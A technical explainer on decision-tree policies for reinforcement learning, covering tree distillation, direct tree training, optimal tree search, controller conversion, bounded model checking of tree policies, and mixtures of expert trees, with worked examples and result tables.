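Later experiments did not show the same advantage for the weighting. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tested both methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size performed about equally well. They suggest that the teacher's Q-values may have been poor, or that limiting the number of leaves rather than the depth made a difference. Their trees also used oblique splits, but Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found little difference with ordinary axis-aligned trees too. On the 500-step cart-pole,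 VIPER's trees of depth 8 averaged 480, and a simplified version without the weighting averaged 476. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports similar performance for small trees. The tenfold saving on Pong may therefore depend on the teacher and on how the tree's size is limited.

The type of split mattered more in the experiments of Kohler and colleagues. Their oblique splits test the difference between two variables, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. Oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while axis-aligned trees did not come close to the teachers' scores even with many nodes. The oblique trees still failed on two walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Oblique trees can be smaller, but their slanted leaf regions are a drawback for the verifier.

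### Training the tree directly

Distillation first optimises a network and then tries to copy it into a tree. SYMPOL, a method from Marton and colleagues, skips the copying step and trains an axis-aligned tree directly on the reward. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.

SYMPOL starts from a complete tree of fixed depth. Each test has a score for every state variable and a separate threshold for each, and the tree uses only the variable with the highest score. If that variable has the value $s_i$ and the threshold $\tau_i$, the result of the test is

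$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at $z = 0$, so rounding its output gives 1 when the variable is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. For example, if the pole's angle is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.01, $\sigma(0.01)$ is about 0.5025, which rounds to 1.

The rounding makes the tree's splits yes-or-no decisions, but it also removes the gradient. SYMPOL therefore uses a *straight-through operator*, which keeps the rounding when computing actions and ignores it when computing gradients. In the example, the slope of $\sigma$ is about 0.25, and training uses this slope to decide how to move the threshold. This gradient is only approximate, but the policy is a hard tree throughout training, so it needs no conversion at the end.

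Trees are harder to train stably than neural networks, because a change to a test near the root can send many states to different leaves. To compensate, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training progresses, eventually 128 times as much as at the start. It also trains a neural network alongside the tree to estimate future rewards. The policy doesn't use this network after training, so a verifier can ignore it.

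Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL's trees with networks and with trees of depth 8 distilled from those networks by the simplified version of VIPER. Higher returns are better, and the tree sizes are averages.

| Task | Network's return | Distilled tree's return | Distilled tree's nodes | SYMPOL's return | SYMPOL's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 315 | 500 | 39 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | 173 | −80 | 79 |
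| Lunar lander | 241 | −150 | 270 | −57 | 55 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 96 | 312 | 94 | 23 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | 388 | −323 | 56 |

SYMPOL's trees were much smaller in every task and lost far less on the lunar lander and the pendulum, but on the lunar lander they still scored about 300 points below the network. Training a tree directly avoids the loss from copying a network, but a small axis-aligned tree still cannot express a policy that needs slanted boundaries, and the training may not find the best tree of a given size.

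SYMPOL's 39-node tree achieves a perfect cart-pole score of 500. Bastani and colleagues found a tree with only three nodes, but their version of the task lasted 200 steps, and keeping the cart within its limits is harder over 500.

The experiments also show that a teacher's score is a poor predictor of how well the trees distilled from it will perform. When Marton and colleagues replaced PPO with an older training algorithm, A2C, the networks still scored 500 on the cart-pole, but the score of the distilled trees of depth 8 fell from 476 to 223. The A2C networks may have learned less settled policies that are harder to copy, though Marton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

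Copying a policy into a tree can also lose performance when the teacher is itself a kind of tree. In a *soft* decision tree, each test uses a weighted sum of variables and sends a state partly left and partly right, so the tree can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. Such trees scored 500 on the cart-pole task, but only 128 after conversion into hard, axis-aligned trees.

### Finding the best small tree

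VIPER and SYMPOL cannot show that the tree they produce is the best possible for its size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, a method that can do this for environments with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. OMDT formulates the search for a tree as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

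The main variable, $x_{s,a}$, measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for that action, the program maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$$

under the constraint that, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\, x_{s',a}.$$

The constraint lets the policy act in a state only as often as it starts there, with probability $p_0(s)$, or arrives there from other states. Without further constraints, the solution is the best policy of any kind.

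OMDT then adds binary variables that describe a tree of fixed depth. Each test must use one state variable and one threshold, and each leaf must have one action. Another constraint forces $x_{s,a}$ to be zero if the tree does not choose action $a$ in state $s$. A standard solver searches for the best tree and tracks an upper bound on how well any tree of that depth can perform. When its best tree reaches the bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal for that depth.

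Vos and Verwer tested OMDT on 13 small problems with trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1. On eight problems the small trees scored close to 1, and within two hours the solver proved seven of its trees optimal. OMDT equalled or beat VIPER on 11 problems. It is limited mainly by problem size. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it reached only 0.43 in two hours, while VIPER reached 0.80 in 21 seconds. OMDT also cannot handle the cart-pole's continuous states without first dividing them into a finite number of cells.

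The largest differences show a weakness of imitation. In one problem, the policy must cross a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT scored 0.68. The teacher's route often passed through the right-hand part of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But its tree was too small to follow the whole route and never reached that part, and it didn't have enough leaves to avoid holes on the left. OMDT found a simpler route that a small tree could follow from start to finish.

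VIPER's bound does not rule out this kind of failure. If no tree of the allowed size can imitate the teacher well, $\varepsilon$ is large and the bound guarantees little. A good small tree may still exist, but it would behave differently from the teacher, so imitating the teacher more closely is the wrong way to find it.

### Converting a computed controller

For some finite models, an algorithm can compute a policy, also called a controller, with a guarantee that it meets its specification. The policy is often a table with one row for each state, and can have up to millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) turns such a table into a tree. It keeps splitting the states until all the states in each leaf can share an action, so the tree is correct for every row.

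The tables often allow several actions in a state, so the tool can choose actions that many neighbouring states share, which makes the tree smaller. With this technique, Ashok and colleagues obtained trees with fewer than ten tests in 5 of 10 case studies. A later version, *dtControl 2.0* (2021), also handles controllers for random environments. In one example, it represented a controller with 48 states as a tree of 23 nodes.

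A tree that copies every decision of a policy can be much larger than necessary. On a three-dimensional navigation problem, Vos and Verwer found that dtControl needed 68 tests to reproduce the optimal policy, while OMDT reached the same return with seven. Many of the copied decisions evidently did not affect the return.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shrink the trees. The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable loss in the probability of success or in the expected reward. The tool finds an optimal controller using Storm, a program that computes such quantities exactly or to high precision for probabilistic models. It then discards states where the choice of action hardly matters, such as those from which the best and worst policies succeed almost equally often. After fitting and pruning a tree, it uses Storm again to compute the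 tree's value. If the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, it tries again with less aggressive simplification.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Discarding irrelevant decisions reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss, and a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five.

Across 38 benchmarks, many with tens or hundreds of thousands of states, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes in 15 cases with no tolerance and in 30 cases with a tolerance of 0.01. In 18 of those 30, the tree was a single leaf. Some of these results reflect the benchmark more than the policy. For one mutual-exclusion protocol, the older tool produced a tree of 171,373 nodes and the new one a single leaf, because one simple rule guaranteed success. These small trees also rely on the policy picking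 an available action at random when the tree's action is unavailable, so a real controller has to do the same.

When the goal is safety, a small tolerance can allow a much higher risk of failure. If the best controller avoids failure with probability 0.999, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a tree that avoids it with probability 0.989. The return barely changes, but the risk of failure rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The guarantee applies only from the model's specified initial state, because the tool may discard decisions in states that are unlikely to occur from there.

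### Which guarantees survive the conversion

A distilled tree and its teacher network are different policies, so a proof about one does not apply to the other. If the tree is verified but the network is deployed, the deployed policy is unverified.

A guarantee for the teacher doesn't carry over to the tree, even if the two nearly always agree. Suppose a tree chooses the teacher's action 99.9% of the time and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent. The chance that it agrees throughout a 500-step episode is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. In the other 39% of episodes, the tree departs from the teacher at least once. Most of these departures may be harmless, but the proof for the teacher does not cover the states they lead to.

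In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a fault that distillation had introduced into a tree policy. The teacher and its 31-node tree both had perfect average returns over the test episodes, but Z3 found a start near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The teacher did not fail from that start, though the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

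An exact conversion preserves guarantees. If the tree chooses the same action as the original controller in every state that the proof covers, the closed loop is identical and the proof still holds. When the original allows several actions, the proof must cover every combination of choices the tree could make. Any combination of optimal actions is acceptable for a pure safety property, but may not be for a property that requires reaching a goal. Kinská and colleagues give an example with two states, each of which has one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. Every action is optimal by itself, since the policy can still reach the goal on the next move. But a tree that picks the second action in both states moves back and forth between them forever.

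## How is safety proved for a fixed number of steps?

The standard way to prove a property of a closed loop over a fixed horizon is *bounded model checking*. Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 1999, and engineers now use it widely to check computer hardware. It checks whether the system can get from a start state to a bad state in at most $n$ steps (Tripakis, 2019, *Formal Verification*). A program writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a path exists, and passes it to a solver. For a tree policy with real-valued states, this is usually an SMT solver such as Z3.

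The usual procedure starts with a small $n$ and checks whether the formula has a solution. If it does, that solution is a shortest possible counterexample, because the smaller values of $n$ gave none. If it doesn't, the policy is safe for $n$ steps, and the check is repeated for $n + 1$. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2022), this proves a system correct for all time only if one knows a maximum $n$ large enough to reveal any violation.

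### The formula for a tree policy

The formula contains a separate copy of the state variables for every time step, $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. A solution gives a value to every copy, so it describes a whole trajectory. If the tree has leaf regions $R_1, \dots, R_L$ with actions $a_1, \dots, a_L$, and $f$ is the environment model, the formula is

$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigwedge_{i=1}^{L} \big(s_t \in R_i \Rightarrow s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_i)\big) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{T} s_t \notin S_{\text{safe}} .$$

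The large $\bigwedge$ means every listed condition must hold, and the large $\bigvee$ means at least one must. The formula describes a trajectory that starts in the start set, follows the closed loop at every step and leaves the safe set at some point.

The middle part encodes the tree as one implication for each leaf and time step, of the form "if the state is in region $i$, apply action $i$". An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. The state is in exactly one region at each step, so only that region's implication determines the next state.

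The property to be proved is that if a trajectory starts in $S_0$ and follows the closed loop, it stays safe for $T$ steps. The formula is the negation of this property, so the property is proved if the formula has no solution.

*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of translation is exact for tree policies. Every solution corresponds to a real trajectory of the modelled system, and every trajectory that matches the query corresponds to a solution.

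### Two steps of the cart-pole

The three-node tree that pushes left if $\omega \leq 0$ and right otherwise gives a formula short enough to write out. Let $u_t$ be −1 for a push to the left and 1 for a push to the right. For small angles and the benchmark's constants, a step of 0.02 seconds adds about $0.316\,\theta$ to the angular velocity because of gravity, and a push changes it by about 0.293 in the opposite direction to the push. The formula for two steps is

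$$
\begin{aligned}
& |\theta_0| \leq 0.05 \;\wedge\; |\omega_0| \leq 0.05 \\
\wedge\;\; & (\omega_0 \leq 0 \Rightarrow u_0 = -1) \;\wedge\; (\omega_0 > 0 \Rightarrow u_0 = 1) \\
\wedge\;\; & \theta_1 = \theta_0 + 0.02\,\omega_0 \;\wedge\; \omega_1 = \omega_0 + 0.316\,\theta_0 - 0.293\,u_0 \\
\wedge\;\; & (\omega_1 \leq 0 \Rightarrow u_1 = -1) \;\wedge\; (\omega_1 > 0 \Rightarrow u_1 = 1) \\
\wedge\;\; & \theta_2 = \theta_1 + 0.02\,\omega_1 \;\wedge\; \omega_2 = \omega_1 + 0.316\,\theta_1 - 0.293\,u_1 \\
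\wedge\;\; & \big(|\theta_1| > 0.2095 \;\vee\; |\theta_2| > 0.2095\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line defines the start set, and the last describes the violation. The lines between them describe the tree and the motion for each step. The cart's position and velocity are missing because neither the tree nor the pole's motion depends on them, and this property concerns only the angle.

A formula this small can be checked by hand. If $\omega_0 \leq 0$, the tree pushes left, so $\omega_1$ is between 0.227 and 0.309 and $\theta_2$ is between about −0.046 and 0.056. If $\omega_0 > 0$, the same calculation gives the mirror image, with $\theta_2$ between −0.056 and 0.046. In both cases, $\theta_1$ is at most 0.051 in either direction. Neither angle comes near the limit of 0.2095 in either direction, so the formula has no solution and the tree is safe for two steps.

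The second push, $u_1$, does not affect this result. In the benchmark's model, a push changes the angular velocity first and the angle one step later, so $u_1$ would change the pole's angle only after a third step.

### Mistakes in the formula

A solver proves only the formula it is given, so the encoding needs checking as well as the policy. For example, two of the formulas printed in the paper by Bastani and colleagues do not state the intended check.

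The paper's formula for the game of Pong joins the implications for the regions with "or" instead of "and". For the cart-pole tree above, this would give "if $\omega \leq 0$ then push left, *or* if $\omega > 0$ then push right". Suppose $\omega$ is 0.1. The "if" part of the first implication is then false, so that implication is true, which makes the whole statement true whichever way the cart is pushed. The same happens in every state, because every state is outside at least one region. The formula therefore places no restriction on the next state, and a solver could "refute" any policy by letting the system jump from a safe state to an unsafe one.

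The cart-pole property is printed as "the start state is in $S_0$ *and* the pole stays up", but it should be "*if* the start state is in $S_0$, *then* the pole stays up". A proof requires the property's negation to have no solution. The negation of the printed version always has one, because any start state outside $S_0$ satisfies it, such as a pole that is already lying flat. The printed version therefore can't be proved. *MoËT* (2019), which introduces mixtures of expert trees, repeats this formula.

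Both papers report that the solver found no solution, which is impossible with the formulas as printed. The programs must have used different formulas, presumably the intended ones. The errors in the printed formulas would also have caused false alarms rather than false proofs of safety.

A more dangerous mistake is to let the tree's regions overlap, which can produce a false proof of safety. If the two regions are written as $\omega \leq 0$ and $\omega \geq 0$, both implications apply at $\omega = 0$ and require opposite pushes. No solution can include that state, so the solver excludes every trajectory that passes through it, including any that fail. A gap between the regions leaves the action open for the states in the gap, which can produce a false alarm but not a false proof.

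A simple precaution is to remove the constraint that requires a safety violation and run the solver again. It should now find a trajectory, and a simulator should reproduce it from the same start state. If the solver still finds no solution, the other constraints contradict each other, and the original result does not prove safety.

### The toy Pong proof

Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they built a simpler version of the game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces without friction around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle of length 8 along the bottom. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle. The state has five variables: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The decision tree that controls the paddle has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and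 its actions are left, right and stay.

The aim was to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A bounded check cannot show this directly, but the endless game can be reduced to a finite one because of how the ball moves. The proof assumes that the ball starts in the upper half of the box and moves up or down by at least one unit per step. Bounces reverse its vertical direction but don't reduce its vertical speed. A full trip down and back up covers 40 units, so it takes at most 40 steps.

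It is therefore enough to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half, it returns there within 40 steps. A ball that reaches the bottom can return only by bouncing off the paddle, since a miss ends the game. The statement covers every horizontal position of the ball, every paddle position and every permitted velocity, so the state in which the ball returns is also a start state. The statement then applies again from that state, and so on indefinitely. A statement that leads back to its own starting conditions is called an *inductive invariant*.

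Both the ball's motion and the tree are linear within each region of the state space, including the regions where the ball bounces, so the formula contains only linear equations and inequalities. Z3 took just under 5 seconds for each check. The tree failed at first because of the fault near the edge of the screen, but passed after either of two small repairs. The proof depends on the ball's minimum speed, because a slower ball might need more than 40 steps to return, and the check would then have to cover more steps.

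### The ten-step cart-pole proof

Bastani and colleagues' safety proof for the cart-pole took the Z3 solver only 1.5 seconds, but it covers only ten steps. It also strictly applies only to a linear approximation of the system, which is close to the original equations for small angles.

The cart-pole proof also does not show that the state returns to the start set after ten steps, as the Pong proof does for the ball, so it cannot be repeated to cover the next ten. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for an invariant for the cart-pole too, but they did not find one.

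Ten steps last only 0.2 seconds, so even a poor controller can pass a ten-step check. For example, a controller could ignore the state and push left, right, left, right. In the linear model above, its worst start state has the pole leaning right by 0.05 radians and swinging right at 0.05 radians per second. After ten steps, the pole leans by about 0.107 radians, only half the limit. This controller would pass the check, although it lets the pole exceed the limit at around step 20. The check does rule out a controller that always pushes the same way, which can fail by step 8.

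Experiments with trained trees confirm that the ten-step check is weak. König and colleagues selected six cart-pole trees with average returns of at least 490 out of 500, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL. All six passed a ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. They found actual failures before step 200 in 20 of the 21 trees they trained with VIPER, some of which had lower returns. Their property was stricter than the one Bastani and colleagues proved, because it also required the cart to stay on the track.

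### Why the cost grows with the horizon

A longer proof would be more useful, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. At each step the state is in one of $L$ leaf regions, so over $T$ steps there are up to $L^T$ sequences of leaves. If the dynamics are linear, each sequence on its own is easy to check, because fixing the leaves removes every "if" from the formula and leaves one or more linear programs. The difficulty is in the number of sequences:

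| Tree | Leaves | Steps | Sequences of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node cart-pole tree | 2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Three-node cart-pole tree | 2 | 200 | about $10^{60}$ |
| SYMPOL's 39-node cart-pole tree | 20 | 10 | about $10^{13}$ |
| Toy Pong tree | 16 | 40 | about $10^{48}$ |

The search for a solution can take exponentially longer as the horizon grows, but the formula itself grows much more slowly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the part describing the policy is proportional in size to $T$ times the number of paths through the tree, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles that part.

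These counts are upper limits, and many sequences are impossible. In the two-step example, the tree can't push left twice in a row, because the first push always makes the angular velocity positive. Only two of the four two-step sequences can occur, and only four of the eight three-step sequences. Once a solver has ruled out "left, left" at the start, it can discard every longer sequence that begins that way. This is how Z3 could finish the Pong proof in under 5 seconds, despite the $10^{48}$ conceivable sequences. The number of sequences is therefore a poor predictor of how long a particular proof will take, though it explains why no solver is guaranteed to be fast for every tree.

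Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measured how solving time grows with the number of steps in a small example where a taxi collects three passengers on a 10-by-10 grid. The policy was an ensemble of five trees of depth 10, which vote on each move. They used Z3 to find trajectories in which the taxi collects a particular passenger first even though another is closer. Finding one took about 0.25 seconds on average for six steps and between 0.44 and 0.49 seconds for nine, so three extra steps nearly doubled the time. They measured only these short horizons, and finding a trajectory that exists is often easier than proving that none does.

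Z3 was far slower on the teacher, a neural network with 300 ReLU nodes, than on the trees. After 20 minutes, it had not found a trajectory of even two steps. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and a specialised network verifier would probably have done better. Between 77% and 90% of the trajectories that Z3 found for the trees were also trajectories of the network, so the trees can help to find suspicious behaviour in the teacher.

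### Following boxes instead of solving formulas

The verifier of König and colleagues tracks boxes of states instead of using one large formula. It starts with the whole start set as a box and cuts it along the tree's splits, which gives at most $L$ pieces with one action each. It moves each piece forward by one step and draws a new box around the result. It repeats this for every new box and stops if any extends beyond the safe set. To save memory, it discards any box that lies inside another box with the same action.

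This method works with the benchmark's nonlinear equations, so it needs no linear approximation, but the new boxes it produces are slightly too large. The excess is typically at most 0.02% of the box's width per step, but it accumulates. When it pushes a box just over a split, the box is cut in two, and one of the pieces then follows an action that no real trajectory would take there. Marzari and colleagues describe how over-approximations for neural networks also become looser as the horizon grows.

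The number of boxes still grows with the horizon, and the verifier runs out of memory before the proof is complete. König and colleagues retrained their cart-pole trees on the failures the verifier found, then checked them again. The verifier proved the retrained trees safe for an average of at least 92.7 steps, or almost two seconds, about nine times as long as in the earlier proofs. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs and did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps.

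The same verifier did reach 200 steps on another standard problem, the mountain car. A car in a valley must swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and the property to prove is that it reaches the top in time. In 53 of 60 runs, König and colleagues obtained a retrained tree that provably does so from every start position. The car's state consists only of position and velocity, and it always starts at rest, so the start set is a range of positions. They divided this range into 16,384 short intervals and checked each one. Dividing the cart-pole's four-dimensional start box into about as many pieces would give only 11 divisions along each axis, so each piece would be fairly large.

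## What does a mixture of expert trees add, and what does it cost the verifier?

An axis-aligned tree can approximate a slanted boundary only with a staircase of boxes, and a finer staircase needs more leaves. A *mixture of expert trees* avoids this by combining several trees, called experts, through a *gate*. The gate compares weighted sums of the state variables to select one expert or set how much each contributes. Vasić, Petrović and colleagues proposed this model, MoËT, in a 2019 preprint and published it in *Neural Networks* in 2022. Its slanted boundaries can make a policy much smaller, but they remove some of the shortcuts that make axis-aligned trees easy to verify.

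### A diagonal boundary

Vasić and colleagues illustrate the problem with a square grid that has exits on its left and right sides. A player starts in a random cell and loses 0.1 points per move, so it should leave as quickly as possible. The best policy is to go left in every cell below the diagonal and right in every cell above it. They copied this policy into axis-aligned trees with VIPER and into mixtures with two experts. All the copies were perfect, but their sizes differed:

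| Cells per side | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Nodes in the mixture | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the smallest grid, the mixture's gate tests whether $1.06x + 1.11y$ is above 4, where $x$ and $y$ are the cell's coordinates, counted from zero. One expert always goes left and the other always goes right, so neither needs a test of its own. A larger grid needs different numbers in the gate but no extra nodes.

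Counting nodes slightly understates the mixture's size, because its gate stores a weight for every variable, while a tree's test stores one variable and one threshold. But to follow a slanted boundary in $d$ variables with $k$ steps along each, a tree's staircase needs on the order of $k^{d-1}$ boxes, while the gate needs only one more weight for each extra variable. With ten steps per variable, the tree needs about ten boxes on the two-variable grid and about 1,000 in the cart-pole's four dimensions.

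### How the mixture chooses an action

Each leaf of an expert contains a probability for every action instead of a single action. The mixture averages these probabilities, using the gate's weights:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} g_i(s)\, P_i(a \mid s), \qquad g_i(s) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_i = w_i \cdot s + b_i .$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $P_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that expert $i$ assigns to action $a$, and $z_i$ is a linear score for expert $i$. The formula for $g_i$ is the *softmax* function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The policy then takes the action with the highest total probability.

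For example, suppose that in some cart-pole state the gate favours expert 1, which slightly prefers left, over expert 2, which strongly prefers right.

| | Gate's weight | Probability of left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expert 2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The mixture pushes right, even though the expert with the larger weight prefers left.

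### Training the gate and the trees

Gradient methods can train the gate because it is smooth, but they cannot train the trees. Vasić and colleagues therefore use a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is which expert should handle each state.

The method estimates this choice with *responsibilities*. If the teacher takes action $a_i$ in the training state $s_i$, the responsibility of expert $j$ for that state is

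$$h_{ij} = \frac{g_j(s_i)\, P_j(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_{l} g_l(s_i)\, P_l(a_i \mid s_i)} .$$

An expert gets a high responsibility if the gate gives it a high weight and it predicts the teacher's action. If the teacher pushes right in the state above, expert 1 has a responsibility of $0.27 / 0.63 \approx 0.43$ and expert 2 has $0.36 / 0.63 \approx 0.57$. Expert 2 has the higher responsibility because it gave that action a much higher probability.

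With the responsibilities held fixed, training tries to increase

$$\sum_{i,j} h_{ij} \log g_j(s_i) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} h_{ij} \log P_j(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The first sum depends only on the gate and the second only on the trees, so no gradient has to pass through a tree. In each round, the algorithm fits a new tree for every expert, weighting each state by that expert's responsibility. It then moves the gate's weights a small step along the gradient of the first sum. For a single state, the gradient with respect to the score $z_j$ is $h_{ij} - g_j(s_i)$. In the example, this is about −0.17 for expert 1 and 0.17 for expert 2, so the gate shifts towards expert 2, which predicted the teacher better.

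The trees need a small change to CART. A common measure of how well its splits separate the actions is the *Gini impurity*,

$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2 ,$$

where $p_a$ is the fraction of states in a node that have action $a$. The impurity is zero if they all have the same action. Vasić and colleagues replace the fraction of states with the fraction of the total responsibility. Take a node with four states:

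| State | Teacher's action | Responsibility of expert 1 | Responsibility of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | right | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary CART counts two states for each action, which gives the highest possible impurity for two actions, 0.5. For expert 1, the "left" states have a total responsibility of 1.6 out of 2.0, so $p_{\text{left}} = 0.8$, $p_{\text{right}} = 0.2$ and

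$$G = 1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32 .$$

If expert 1's tree stops here, its leaf gives "left" a probability of 0.8. Expert 2 also has an impurity of 0.32, but its leaf gives "right" a probability of 0.8. In the next round, these probabilities increase expert 1's responsibility for the "left" states and expert 2's for the "right" states, so the experts specialise and the gate learns to separate their regions.

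Expectation–maximisation normally guarantees that no round makes the model fit the data worse. This version loses that guarantee because CART builds each tree greedily and reduces impurity instead of directly maximising the second sum. Vasić and colleagues run the procedure inside VIPER's imitation loop and keep the best policy from 40 rounds.

### Removing the exponentials from the gate

SMT solvers work well with linear formulas, but the softmax gate contains exponentials, for which they have no efficient general procedure. Vasić and colleagues therefore define a hard version, MoËT$_h$, that uses only the expert with the largest weight. In the earlier example, that is expert 1, so the policy pushes left.

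The hard version needs only the order of the weights, not their values. All the weights have the same positive denominator, so removing it does not change which is largest. The exponential function always increases, so removing it doesn't change the order either:

$$\arg\max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \;=\; \arg\max_i e^{z_i} \;=\; \arg\max_i z_i .$$

Expert $i$ therefore answers wherever its linear score is the highest, that is, where

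$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot s + (b_i - b_j) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other expert } j .$$

These inequalities divide the state space into one flat-sided region per expert. Let $G_i$ be the region of expert $i$, and let $R_{i,\ell}$ and $a_{i,\ell}$ be the region and action of its leaf $\ell$. The part of the bounded query that describes one step is then

$$\bigwedge_{i} \bigwedge_{\ell} \big(s_t \in G_i \wedge s_t \in R_{i,\ell} \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{i,\ell})\big).$$

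A mixture of expert trees adds only the condition $s_t \in G_i$ to the formula for a single tree. This condition is also linear, so the formula stays linear as long as the environment model is linear.

The encoding has to handle ties between experts. If two experts have equal scores and choose different actions, the inequalities above require both actions at once. This can produce a false proof of safety, just as overlapping leaf regions can for a single tree. One solution is to break every tie in favor of the lower-numbered expert, in both the formula and the running policy. The running policy should also compare the linear scores directly, because rounding in the exponentials can create ties that are not in the formula.

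A solver can also answer questions about the hard mixture alone, such as whether it is equivalent to another policy or in which states the two differ. Local robustness can be computed in polynomial time, as it can for a single tree with oblique splits. With $E$ experts of at most $L$ leaves each, the policy has at most $EL$ flat-sided regions, and a linear program can find the distance to each one.

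### Why the soft version is harder

Vasić and colleagues verified only hard mixtures. In a soft mixture, every expert affects every decision, so a verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. With eight experts of 16 leaves each, a hard mixture has 128 expert-and-leaf cases, while a soft one has up to $16^8$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

A soft mixture whose gate gives every expert the same weight is an average of trees. The puzzle construction that Kantchelian and colleagues used for tree ensembles therefore also works for soft mixtures, once its leaf values are rescaled to fit probabilities. So deciding whether a soft mixture ever takes a given action is NP-hard when the number of experts has no limit.

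The exponentials are a further obstacle. With two actions, let $c_i$ be the probability of left minus the probability of right in the current leaf of expert $i$. The mixture pushes left if

$$\sum_i c_i\, e^{z_i} > 0 .$$

The exponentials remain after the common denominator cancels. With three or more experts, the boundary between left and right is generally curved, so linear arithmetic cannot describe it exactly.

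With only two experts, the exponentials can still be removed. If expert 1 prefers left and expert 2 prefers right, the condition becomes

$$z_1 - z_2 > \ln\!\left(\frac{-c_2}{c_1}\right),$$

which is linear in the state. In the earlier example, $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = -0.8$, so the mixture pushes left only if expert 1's score is higher by at least $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. A solver can use a lower and an upper bound for the logarithm and allow either action in the tiny gap between them. The smallest soft mixtures could therefore have gone through the same kind of check as the hard ones. For larger ones, Vasić and colleagues suggest building on methods for verifying tree ensembles.

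Choosing the hard version can reduce performance. Vasić and colleagues argue that it rarely does, because training tends to give one expert nearly all the weight in each region. Their results mostly support this, but soft mixtures beat hard ones in both return and agreement with the teacher on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the policy must swing up. In a classification test on a credit-rating dataset, the soft mixture had an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of 0.81, while the hard mixture and a single tree both had 0.76.

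### Returns compared with single trees

The preprint compares mixtures with VIPER's trees on five tasks, and the journal version adds the pendulum. For each task, Vasić and colleagues trained many policies of different sizes, selected those with the best combinations of return and agreement with the teacher, and ran them again. The table shows the highest return of any mixture, hard or soft, in the selection round and in the rerun.

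| Task | Teacher's return | Best mixture at selection | Its structure | Best mixture when run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (200 steps) | 200 | 200 | 2 experts, depth 0 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −68.6 | −68.7 | 16 experts, depth 0 | −70.7 |
| Mountain car | −105.3 | −96.8 | 6 experts, depth 1 | −97.9 |
| Lunar lander | 190.9 | 261.9 | 7 experts, depth 0 | 256.9 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 16 experts, depth 21 | 21 |
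| Pendulum | −158.1 | −120.3 | 2 experts, depth 12 | −130.1 |

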